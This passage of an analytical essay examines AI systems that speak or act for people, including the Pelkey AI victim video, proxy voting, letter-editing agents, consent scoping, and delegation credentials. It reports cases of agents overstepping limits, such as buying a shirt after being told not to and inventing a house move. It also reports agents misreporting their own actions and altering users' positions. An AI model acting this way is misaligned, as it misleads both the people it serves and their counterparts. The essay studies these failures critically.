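A surrogate who uses substituted judgment is close to a delegate, and one who uses best interests is close to a trustee. The comparison with a delegate is loose, because the sister may have no instruction to follow and must then guess what her brother would have said about something they never discussed. Her own opinions can easily influence that guess, much as a model's default influenced the AI proxies' votes.

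The best-interests standard gives almost no guidance in Pelkey's case, because no sentence the judge imposed could benefit him unless, as some philosophers think, the dead still have an interest in how others remember them. Wales was attempting substituted judgment, and relatives are not especially good at it. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that had asked patients about treatment in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's preferences.

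People make these mistakes partly because they tend to attribute their own preferences to the person they are deciding for. Wales was careful by the standards of medical surrogates and seems to have avoided this. She gave her brother a view she did not hold, and told an interviewer that she had tried not to make him say what she was feeling.

### A model of one patient

Since relatives are wrong about a third of the time, ethicists have proposed helping them with an algorithm. A *patient preference predictor* would estimate what a patient wants from the known preferences of people who are similar in ways such as age, sex and background. Critics object that this is the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most 70-year-old men in a patient's position would refuse a ventilator, they argue, that has nothing to do with the reasons this patient might have.

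Earp and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a language model trained on material from the individual patient, such as their writing and earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions would reflect the patient's own values more directly and could relieve relatives of some of the burden of guessing.

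The article argues that such a system is feasible but does not test one. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins and found that their answers stayed closer to the model's default than to the people they copied. A medical predictor with the same fault would give doctors the model's default answer and present it as the patient's. It might also lack relevant data, since a patient can leave behind thousands of messages, none of them relevant to a decision about ventilators.

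Accuracy would not answer every objection. Mainz (2023), in *The Patient Preference Predictor and the Objection from Higher-Order Preferences*, points out that people can have preferences about how others work out what they want. Someone might prefer a husband's guess to a machine's more accurate prediction. Mainz was writing about the earlier, statistical predictor, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a model trained on a patient's private messages. The obvious answer is to ask people while they can still reply. They could also check the model's predictions and correct them, which would test the model on the person whose preferences matter.

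Even a perfect predictor of this kind would not justify a video like Pelkey's. A doctor could use it to learn that a patient would probably refuse a treatment, and it would not need to impersonate him. Likewise, a sister who refuses a transfusion for her brother signs the form in her own name rather than animating his face to make him appear to refuse it.

### What could show that the words were Pelkey's

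The best evidence would be something Pelkey had said or written. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that Wales could have described Pelkey's belief in forgiveness to the court, or had the avatar read out something he had written about it. The state pointed to a written statement of his. If it dealt with forgiveness, it would support the words "I always have".

Nobody can have evidence for the clause "and I still do", because it describes what Pelkey believes after Horcasitas shot him. Sellitti points out that a terrible event can reverse a lifelong conviction, and mentions supporters of the death penalty who turned against it after someone they loved was murdered. A man who preached forgiveness might likewise have found that he could not forgive the shooting. The most relevant evidence would be how Pelkey had treated someone who had seriously wronged him.

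The opinions of people who knew Pelkey are some evidence of what he would have said. Wales collected 48 statements, from people as different as her brother's primary school teacher and the soldiers he served with. When she sat down after the video, another brother told her that this was what Pelkey would have said. But he had just watched a moving video of Pelkey saying it, and he and Wales drew on many of the same memories. It would have been more convincing if ten people who had not seen the script had each written down what they thought Pelkey would have told Horcasitas, and eight of them had written that he would forgive him.

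Even then, the evidence would support the gist better than the script. A question about a ventilator calls for one prediction, while the video made several, about God, friendship and what Pelkey would feel towards his killer. If three such claims were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The real claims were surely connected, so this figure is too low, but each extra detail still made an error in the script more likely.

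The video's delivery also added claims. Melanie Foote, of Kentucky's public defender agency, worries about AI giving a dead person a tone or facial expression that was never theirs. Court interpreters have to preserve a speaker's tone as well as the words, but Pelkey never spoke these words, so there was no tone to preserve. Somebody decided how warmly he should address Horcasitas, and the judge, who had never met Pelkey, called the result genuine.

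### Speaking as "I"

If Wales had said "my brother would have forgiven you", she would have been reporting her own belief. The judge could have considered how well she knew him and what she hoped to gain, and the defence could have answered her. "I believe in forgiveness", spoken by a likeness of Pelkey's face and voice, leaves out that Wales is the one who holds this belief about him. It also claims more than that Pelkey was likely to forgive, since it is true only if he is there and believes it.

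Defenders of the video have reasonable replies. Wales had introduced it, no jury saw it, and judges are used to emotional statements. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Kim that sincere attempts to represent a dead victim's voice are probably the least objectionable use of AI to create false statements. Renée Williams, who heads the National Center for Victims of Crime, says that impact statements are more about healing than about the sentence. The video did help the family, and Wales's teenage son thanked her because he had needed to hear from his uncle one last time. However, he could have watched it just as well after sentencing.

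The avatar said that it had been recreated with AI, but left out the more important disclosure, that Stacey Wales had written its words. It also spoke about the AI recreation in the first person, as Pelkey, referring to "my picture" and "my voice profile". Later it called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, which largely undercut the disclosure. A caption naming Wales as the author throughout the video would have been better. It might still have failed, since Lang knew he was hearing Pelkey as the family saw him and still took the words as Pelkey's.

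A label can tell the audience that AI made the video, but only Pelkey could have consented to it. Similarly, telling a landlord that AI wrote a tenant's letter does not mean that the tenant agreed to it. People accept eulogies given without the dead person's permission, but a eulogist doesn't claim to be the dead person. While working on the video, Wales recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needed her voice. That comes close to agreeing that they may recreate it, but it does not settle who may choose the words or whether a court may hear them.

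Forgiveness makes the lack of consent more serious because forgiving is an act, and nobody can do it for you by correctly predicting that you would. A surrogate's refusal of treatment counts as a decision because the law gives her the power to make it. Nobody had given Wales the power to forgive Horcasitas on her brother's behalf, and she understood this better than most people who watched the video. But she was wrong to think that leaving out one sentence would keep forgiveness out of the video, because the face, the voice and the talk of friendship all implied it.

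The appeals court was therefore right, and its reason would apply even to an accurate script. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read her brother's lines herself at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." That change matters more than she suggests, because everyone in the room will see who is speaking. Gault reports that the judge will again be Todd Lang, who has already seen the video.

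## Five tests for when an improvement becomes a betrayal

Stacey Wales believed that her brother would have said what she wrote for him. The appeals judges were more concerned with what the video led the sentencing judge to believe. These are two tests of a representative, and the earlier cases suggest three more.

- *Same result:* what follows is worth as much to the principal as what would have followed if they had acted themselves.
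- *Approval:* the principal, on seeing what the representative said, approves it.
- *Better-informed self:* the principal would approve it if they knew more and had thought for longer.
- *Justification:* the representative can justify the departure to the principal by the principal's own interests.
- *Counterpart:* the message does not mislead the counterpart about what the principal believes, wants or has experienced.

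All five sound reasonable, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### The same result

Jarrett and colleagues defend a version of the same-result test for AI agents that take part in group discussions. Under their version, an agent may say anything that doesn't change the outcome.

The test is right about the second snowboard, which left its owner worse off.

But suppose a shop refunds anyone who returns a kettle within thirty days. A customer's agent asks for the refund and falsely adds that the customer's husband has lost his job. The shop pays what it would have paid anyway, so the agent passes the test.

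The formal definition can rule out this lie if its range of procedures includes one in which the shop checks stories and turns liars away, because the customer would then lose the refund, but somebody has to choose that range. Jarrett and colleagues also consider a stricter definition that compares discussions step by step. They prove that if it covers every possible procedure, only an exact copy of the person passes, so a representative that improves on what the person said would fail. On either definition, the payoffs depend only on the final outcome, so a customer's shame at the story about her husband would not count.

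Another gap appears in voting. One ballot almost never decides a large election, so a proxy that votes against its principal's wishes will nearly always leave the result unchanged.

If the test required a result at least as good, rather than the same one, a representative could do better than someone like Pitkin's Jones, but the lie about the kettle would still pass.

### Approval

Agency law relies on approval when it lets a principal ratify an unauthorised act, and much of AI training relies on approval too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach to alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) as "preference matching". In the best-known method, people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

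Matt Robb's keyboard sale shows how the test works. If he had seen "Yep I'm here!" before it went out, he would have stopped it, because he wasn't there.

Asking the person to approve a change works less well as a test when the change is flattering. Suppose a job applicant writes that she helped run a vaccination clinic, and an AI system changes this to say that she led it. She likes the sound of that, half remembers it that way, and approves, but the employer still reads something false. People can also reject an accurate version. A witness who gave a confused answer might well prefer a tidier translation, which is one reason courts don't let witnesses choose how their answers are translated.

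Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a theoretical worry that a system trying to maximise its total reward across tasks has an incentive to steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. If the reward is approval, a letter-writing system would do best with users who want pleasant letters, so it might encourage users to want them.

### A better-informed self

An obvious fix is to ask what people would approve if they knew the facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is therefore for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

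Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity should pursue "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, in so far as people's wishes would then agree. When an AI writes a letter or casts a vote on one person's behalf, only that person's wish under those conditions matters. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, Yudkowsky describes how a machine might work out that wish. The machine models how the person makes decisions and separates what they ultimately want from what they believe about the world. It then replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. If the person was about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, the modelled person now chooses water.

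A person's informed self can be close to their actual self or far from it. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if the actual person would readily agree after an explanation, medium if it would take extended education and argument, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. Leaving the cat out of the boiler letter involves a short distance, since the tenant would agree as soon as somebody mentioned the lease, and the test gives the right answer.

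The test goes wrong with Margaret, the invented Republican whose proxy voted for a pension despite her belief in self-reliance. The model has to imagine what a better-informed Margaret would want, and the Margaret it imagines will agree with whatever it predicts. A defender of the proxy could therefore justify the vote by saying that she would want the pension if she understood the next thirty years, and a representative could excuse almost any paternalistic decision in the same way.

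Yudkowsky saw this danger in dealings between people. He argues that someone helping a friend should not infer what the friend would want past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to interfere. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, but an AI system that writes to landlords is more like a person helping a friend.

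He wanted even a superintelligence's distant extrapolations to have more power to prevent things than to make them happen. If the AI could not predict what people would want, he thought it should call a programmer instead of guessing. This is also good advice for an AI representative. If it doubts the tenant's threat, it should hold the letter and ask before sending a different one.

### Advisers who know everything

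Philosophers were asking what people would want if they were fully informed long before anyone thought of having a machine answer the question. Many hoped to use the answer to define what is good for a person. The simplest definition fails because a fully informed person has different needs. As crazy88's post points out, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self would already know and wouldn't want to look it up.

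Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want in the actual self's circumstances. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything relevant about Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Theories of this kind are called *ideal-adviser theories*.

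Connie Rosati objects that people may not care what such an adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy that she lacks to understand how this feels to her friends, so she may be unmoved by what the adviser wants. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a similar point about David, whose informed self might become a music fan and want him to go to a festival. It seems odd to call the festival good for David if he has no feeling for music and wouldn't enjoy it.

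Rosati also doubts that an ideal adviser could exist. To compare a life of sympathy for others with a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser would have to appreciate both fully, but anyone who could do that would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), likewise finds the approach unworkable. Crazy88's post sets out four of Sobel's objections:

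- A person's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice.
- If the adviser has to live each possible life and forget it before living the next, the lives may look quite different once all the memories return.
- Going through all this might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

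The post replies that an AI needs only a reasonable estimate of what someone values, whereas a definition has to be right in every case. The AI could simulate several versions of the person and have them vote and bargain like a parliament, which gives it a way to settle conflicts between them without any of them having to forget a life. But the post admits that this may not answer the objection about being better off dead.

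Another reply is to require less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an adviser who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, rejects theories based on the preferences of an all-knowing self as untenable. He relies instead on the preferences that people can form from accurate information and considered judgement, and allows that how much information they need may depend on the person and the choice.

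Sobel himself later defended a use of informed desires against a challenge from David Enoch. Enoch asked why we should correct people's desires if those desires determine what is good for them. We repair a watch because the right time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information lets people respond to what an option would really be like, just as a clean palate helps someone find out which ice cream they prefer. This justifies only a narrow kind of correction. It would let a proxy consider what a pension would do for Margaret, but not discard her belief in self-reliance, which isn't a mistake about pensions.

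Even a narrow correction can go wrong, because giving someone the missing information may change the interests it was meant to reveal, as Railton warns. A language model may also draw that information from its own default position.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's preferences also drift, or change because they choose new ways of life or adapt to bad circumstances. Their later preferences are then not necessarily better informed than their earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reject preferences as the target of alignment and propose that AI systems should meet the standards of their social role.

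For a general-purpose system, that role is to be a good assistant. A good assistant admits to being unsure what someone wants and does not assume that a wish expressed in one context holds in another. It helps people with hard choices without deciding for them which option is best. It also respects other people's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in these standards to help set them, which would give landlords some say in what a tenant's assistant may write.

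### Reasons that reach the person

The justification test is close to Pitkin's requirement that representatives explain their departures from a principal's wishes. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reaches a similar requirement from Railton's theory. Suppose someone's informed self has converted to a religion, which the evidence permits but does not require. The informed self would like the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to do so. Shemmer therefore requires that the informed self be able, at least in principle, to justify its advice to the actual person, since otherwise the advice becomes "an imposition".

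The test correctly condemns a system that removes the tenant's threat because its training favours polite letters.

But suppose the system removes the threat because the tenant might be evicted, and records this reason in a log that the tenant never opens. The reason is true and concerns the tenant's interests, so the system passes. The tenant still believes that the landlord has been warned. Shemmer's requirement would not help, because it is met if someone the person has good reason to trust can see the justification. That may be enough for a theory of well-being, but a representative should give the principal the reason before sending the message, while the principal can still reject it.

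### What the counterpart ends up believing

The rules against lying to opponents and the codes for court interpreters both protect the people who receive a message. The counterpart test does too, and it correctly rejects the house move that Alé's agent made up. The other participant had no way of knowing it was false.

However, it can miss a serious failure towards the principal. Suppose a woman mainly wants a hospital to apologise for the way staff spoke to her dying mother, but also mentions that it overcharged her for parking. Her AI representative writes a courteous and accurate letter about the parking and leaves out her request for an apology, perhaps because it judges that hospitals rarely apologise. The hospital refunds the money.

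The hospital now thinks she only wanted her money back, but the letter misled it only if it had reason to expect a full list of her complaints. It would have had such a reason if it had asked her to describe everything that went wrong.

### Seven cases

The table applies the five tests to seven of the cases. In the table, a result passes the first test if it is as good for the principal or better. Some verdicts are matters of judgement, especially where nobody asked the principal.

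| Case | Same or better result | Approval | Better-informed self | Justification | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler letter without the cat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Grammar edit that swapped benefits and drawbacks | Unclear | Fail, if the student notices | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Proxy vote for Margaret's pension | Pass | Probably fail | Disputed | Pass on paper | Fail |
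| Habermolt opinion that left out a user's qualifications | Unclear | Fail, if the user reads it | Probably fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ruby sold for $35 instead of $65 | Unclear | Probably pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Invented house move | Pass | Probably fail | Probably fail | Fail | Fail |
| Video of Christopher Pelkey | Unclear | Impossible | Unclear | Impossible | Fail |

The counterpart test rules out most of the cases that look like betrayals, and it is the only test that gives a clear answer about Pelkey. But it isn't enough on its own, because a representative can be honest with the counterpart and still serve the principal badly. The ruby sale passes because the agent told the buyer nothing false, even though the agent probably cost the seller $30. The letter about hospital parking would also pass.

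Two of the tests have a more limited use. The same-result test is a good measure of how skilfully an agent bargains, but a poor measure of whether it spoke faithfully. The better-informed self mainly helps a representative decide when to raise a question. It should settle the matter only if the principal can't be reached, and then only for changes the principal would readily accept.

### Which tests each change needs

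Polishing needs both the approval test and the counterpart test. The principal has usually asked for better wording, so the representative doesn't have to justify each small edit. But people often like a version that makes them sound more certain than they are, so their approval doesn't show that the reader will understand them correctly.

An omission should also pass the strict form of the justification test, which requires the representative to tell the principal its reason. Approval is weak protection here, because people can easily overlook what is no longer on the page. If the representative had told the woman that it was leaving out the apology because hospitals rarely give one, she could have told it to put the apology back. The representative doesn't need to explain trivial omissions, but it should explain leaving out anything the principal deliberately chose to say.

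Reframing needs the same three tests, and the principal has to approve the new reason as well as the conclusion. A useful check is whether they could defend the reason if asked. A tenant who liked the sound of the argument about frozen pipes but never adopted it may be embarrassed when the landlord rings to ask which pipes are at risk.

A person's approval can make a substitution acceptable if the representative replaced a position, but not if it invented a fact. If the tenant knows how an offer to wait two weeks differs from the original demand and approves it before the representative sends it, it becomes the tenant's own offer and passes the counterpart test. Approving the invented doctor doesn't make that invention acceptable, for the same reason that a client's consent doesn't excuse a lawyer's lie.

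### Bargaining, testifying and voting

Whether a message misleads someone depends on what they take it to be. Suppose a tenant would settle a claim for $3,000, and the tenant's lawyer writes that the tenant wants at least $5,000. This is normal in a negotiation. The landlord's lawyer expects an opening demand and will probably reply with a lower figure, so nobody is misled. But if the tenant says under oath that $5,000 is the least they would take, the court will treat this as a fact, so the statement is a lie.

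In a negotiation, the counterpart test allows a great deal of omission and reframing, and more firmness than the principal feels. It does not allow invented events, because buyers who discount "I couldn't go below $60" have no reason to discount "I'm here".

Testimony leaves much less room than advocacy for improving on what a person said. Even polishing can mislead people who are judging a witness, as the interpreters' codes recognise. Improving the witness's argument also does harm, because the court needs to know what the witness remembers and thinks. The Pelkey video put the family's advocacy in the form of Pelkey's own testimony. Opinions on Habermolt should also meet the standard for testimony, because readers want to know what each user thinks.

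A ballot has no tone or argument to adjust, and whoever counts it takes it as one person's choice, with no convention of discounting it as advocacy. A trustee that votes against Margaret's own choice therefore misleads everyone who relies on the count, even if the pension would be good for her. If millions of people used such trustees, the result would partly measure the model's assessment of the policy. A voting proxy also can't defend itself by pointing to a good outcome, as a negotiator can with a good price, because many people vote partly to record what they stand for.

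Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea that standards depend on an AI system's role fits these differences well. The same assistant might bargain for someone and later help them write a witness statement, where the qualities that made it a good bargainer could make it dangerous.

Expectations can change, which is another reason not to rely on the counterpart test alone. If every landlord assumed that AI had softened the letters he received, a softened letter would no longer mislead him. But he would be unable to tell a furious tenant from a patient one, and the furious tenant would have lost a way to make that anger understood.

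For now, a landlord who receives a letter signed by a tenant may read it either as bargaining or as the tenant's own words. If an AI representative can't tell which, it should assume the landlord will read the letter as the tenant's own words, because a landlord who doesn't allow for exaggeration may hold the tenant to something the tenant never meant. If that assumption is wrong, the tenant may lose a little bargaining power.

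## How consent to changes can be scoped

When a tenant reads the finished letter, sees what the AI system changed and sends it, the changes become the tenant's own. Few people will do that for every message, so most consent to changes will be a general permission given in advance. A later change made under that permission is the principal's own only if, when they agreed, they could have foreseen that sort of change and could have refused it while still getting help with the rest.

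Some changes, such as adding the invented doctor, are beyond any permission.

### What "improve this" leaves open

Permission to alter someone's words can be limited in at least five ways. The most obvious is by the *kind of change*. "Improve this" clearly permits polishing and probably permits cutting a sentence that repeats another. It's doubtful whether it permits adding a new reason for a demand the person made, and it doesn't permit adding a new demand.

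Consent can be scoped separately by *subject matter*, because people feel differently about different parts of the same letter. The tenant may not care how the agent changes the sentence about the cold but care a great deal about the one on rent. Subject matter also limits what the agent may add. If the agent finds a real asthma diagnosis in the tenant's e-mail, mentioning it would truthfully strengthen the letter, but the tenant might still be appalled.

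The *audience* can change after the tenant has agreed. A mild letter may work well on a landlord, but if the dispute later reaches a court, the same letter becomes evidence of how firmly the tenant complained, and its mildness may hurt the tenant's case.

*Stakes and reversibility* concern what happens if the change is a mistake. The tenant can undo anything in a draft, but can't take back a letter the landlord has read. Finally, *duration* is whether the permission covers this letter, this dispute or everything until further notice. When the provider installs a new model, a standing permission meant for the old one applies to changes made by a system the tenant has never used.

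A tenant who types "improve this" under a draft gives only some idea of the kind of change they want. The context makes some of the rest clear, since there is one letter, to one landlord, and the tenant will see it before it goes. An agent with standing access to someone's messages lacks that context, as Matt Robb found after he clicked "Allow Always" for Muse. An agent can also make a serious mistake even when its interpretation fits the words of the instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-superseded version of the company's rules for its models, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

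### The developer's defaults

When the user has said nothing, the agent relies on what its developer taught it. OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

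OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that reads instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails in the cases its users didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry e-mail that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user might decide as the user's decision.

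This is close to the position of a lawyer, who may argue with a client but may not settle a case without the client's consent. In the boiler letter, the system may ask whether the tenant really wants to threaten to withhold rent, but it may not remove the threat without telling them. However, the example is about whether to send an e-mail, which is an obvious decision. A model that rewords an e-mail makes dozens of small decisions, and it may not treat softening a sentence as overriding anyone. Editing raises many difficult cases like this, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

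OpenAI also sorts its rules by who can change them. Only OpenAI can change root-level rules. A user can override user-level rules, but only explicitly, while guidelines are weak defaults that context can override implicitly. This distinction between explicit and implied changes is useful for consent. A system might reasonably infer from a tenant's past letters that they like short sentences, but it shouldn't infer from a series of quick approvals that they no longer want to hear about deletions, because they may have approved without reading.

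Under new guidance on context, models should use what they remember about a person without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. So a tenant's remembered preference for a warm tone with colleagues is not a reason to use that tone with a landlord who has ignored three texts.

These rules cover the counterpart mainly through general values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty about what the model knows and does, and care for the circumstances of the people affected, which includes following social and professional norms. Values this broad would rule out the invented doctor, but they don't settle whether a letter may leave out a cat.

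Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and character the company intends Claude to have and is the final authority on that vision. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision increased the difference. Good character helps more than a rule in a situation nobody foresaw. But a user can agree in advance to a rule such as "never delete a sentence without saying so", because they know what the rule will do. Consenting to another party's good judgement is closer to what Mansbridge calls selection, and requires the user to know a fair amount about that judgement.

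Neither document is a promise to the user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's rules let developers direct their own applications within the company's limits, so the developer of a letter-writing service may have set its defaults before the tenant uses it.

### Credentials and records

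If the tenant sets limits on what the agent may do, the landlord can't see them, and neither can a shop or bank that deals with the agent. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would let the other side check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons.

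1. The user logs in with an identity provider, which confirms who they are.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider.
3. The user issues a delegation token, a piece of signed data that names the agent and the limits on what it may do.
4. The agent presents the token to a website or another agent, which checks it with the provider before going ahead.

People don't naturally write limits in a form that a computer can enforce, so South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate them. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write files about a project called Alpha but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects and approves. Ordinary access-control software then enforces the list, so the agent can't open the financial folders even if somebody tricks it.

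The same idea can scope consent by audience, by giving an agent one credential for work and another for private life. It would also reduce disputes over apparent authority, because the other party wouldn't have to guess from appearances. A buyer who could read Muse's limits might have known whether it could agree a price. South and colleagues concede that the translation into rules may be unreliable, that repeated logins are a burden, and that the scheme gives identity providers a lot of sensitive information.

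The limits work best for things a computer can list, such as folders, accounts and recipients. A credential can show that the agent may write to this landlord, but not whether the letter still says what the tenant meant, because a letter with the threat and one without it require the same access.

An agent can make a purchase its user ruled out if the retailer never receives that limit. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The customer may have authorised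 the agent to use the shop weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy stays in the provider's system, so the retailer sees a valid token and completes the sale.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show, in a dispute, what information each participant had. That should help to establish who was at fault, but the shirt is already in the post. Luitel argues that accountability needs more:

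- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the particular task
- limits written for that task, which the user sees and approves before the agent starts
- a trail that connects the records of all the companies involved
- a check against the limits before each action
- records that reveal any later tampering

Only the check before each action would have stopped the purchase. Senator Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep records of what they do for users, but Fortune notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies.

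A checkout system can enforce "no purchases" automatically, but somebody has to read the letter to judge whether it follows the instruction "don't weaken my complaint". For letters, a useful record would keep the tenant's original, the permission and the final version together. The tenant could later use it to prove that the original contained the threat, but the landlord would already have read a letter without it.

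### Showing the changes before sending

The tenant is best placed to judge whether a letter still says what they meant. A system can help by marking its changes, with deletions struck through and additions underlined. Ordinary comparison software should produce the marks, because a model's own account of its work isn't dependable. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways users didn't expect. In about one in ten of these reports, the agent had misreported what it did. One experienced user told the researchers that they now always read the marked changes to their code instead of trusting the agent's summary.

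Marked changes work well for light edits. When a model has rewritten the whole letter, nearly every word is struck through or underlined, and the markup is no easier for the tenant to check than two separate texts. A short list of the claims the model removed, added, strengthened or weakened then helps more. A model has to write this list and may make mistakes, so the original should stay beside it. The list should put important changes, such as a change to the rent, before minor ones like punctuation.

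The tenant should approve the exact text and the exact recipient. Approving a plan gives much less protection. One Reddit user complained of approving a plan only for the agent to do "something else". If the agent changes a sentence after the tenant has approved the letter, the agent needs approval again.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) show in *Assistant or Actor?* how much people mind when an agent skips this step. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, e-mailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work and checking which version of an assignment to submit. They then rated each task from 1 to 5.

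The e-mail task had the lowest average trust rating, at 3.10, while the other tasks scored between 3.80 and 3.95. The students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the e-mail and no more than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the e-mail without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, yet most rated the content as adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it went ahead without approval. High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, but in that task the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting on it.

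The task was to draft and send the e-mail, yet one participant, who admitted telling the agent to send it, thought the agent should have stopped for a review because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". In terms of agency law, this student had authorised sending the e-mail but had not approved the words, and could not have, because they didn't exist yet. Permission to send is separate from permission to choose the content, even when one sentence seems to grant both.

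The study separates unauthorised action from bad output less cleanly than the researchers suggest. The e-mail also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some students may have wanted a preview because they doubted the text. The researchers acknowledge that the e-mail differed from the assignment check in several ways, so they can't say whether irreversibility, the outside reader or something else caused the reaction. The students were also new to such agents and used a test account and made-up documents.

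People may also want a preview but not use it. Hardly any Habermolt users revised what their agent had written, though they could change any of it. A preview may reassure people that they are in control without making them read more closely. This is a reason to keep previews short and put the most important changes first.

### Speaking for someone who is away

Sometimes the person being represented cannot be shown a preview. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) consider AI agents that stand in for an unavailable colleague, drawing on that person's knowledge, views and writing style. They say these *twin agents* may represent the colleague but must never impersonate them or commit them to anything.

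Suppose a designer is on leave, and a colleague asks her twin whether the team can launch in June. The twin could report that in the project brief she called June the earliest safe date. It could also say that she would probably accept June, if it presented this as an inference. But it could not write "Yes, June is fine with me."

Andersson and Elmqvist want the twin to distinguish what the person wrote from what it has inferred, and to show the source where there is one. The Pelkey video did not do this. A label saying that AI wrote the message would not be enough, because without a source, a colleague who doubts the twin's answer can't tell what has gone wrong. The twin may represent the designer poorly, the colleague may not know her real opinion, or the model may have made something up. It is also uncomfortable to question an answer that carries a colleague's name.

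These proposals come from design discussions rather than experiments. Andersson and Elmqvist leave a large part of the problem, the consent of the person represented, to separate research. They mention systems that build a model of someone from screen recordings and messages, and an employee could easily end up with such a twin without agreeing to what it may infer.

The ban on commitments seems right for opinions and promises, where the twin can only guess. It is stricter than necessary for matters the person has already settled. If the designer has said that anyone may book her on Tuesday afternoons, her agent can accept a meeting then without guessing.

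A landlord needs less disclosure if the tenant has approved the exact text, because the letter is then the tenant's. A notice that AI helped to write it might even mislead the landlord into taking the threat less seriously. The landlord needs more disclosure if the agent answers him unsupervised. Few landlords will check a digital credential, but a plain statement would be enough: "This is an automated assistant. I can pass on messages and suggest times for the repair, but I can't agree to anything about the rent."

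### How often to ask

People complain more about agents that ask too little than about agents that ask too much. In the Reddit reports that Mittal and colleagues collected, acting on something consequential without asking made up 4.2 per cent of failures, and asking needlessly made up 1.2 per cent. These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often either happens, and people may not bother to post about an unnecessary question. The Reddit communities were also mostly about programming.

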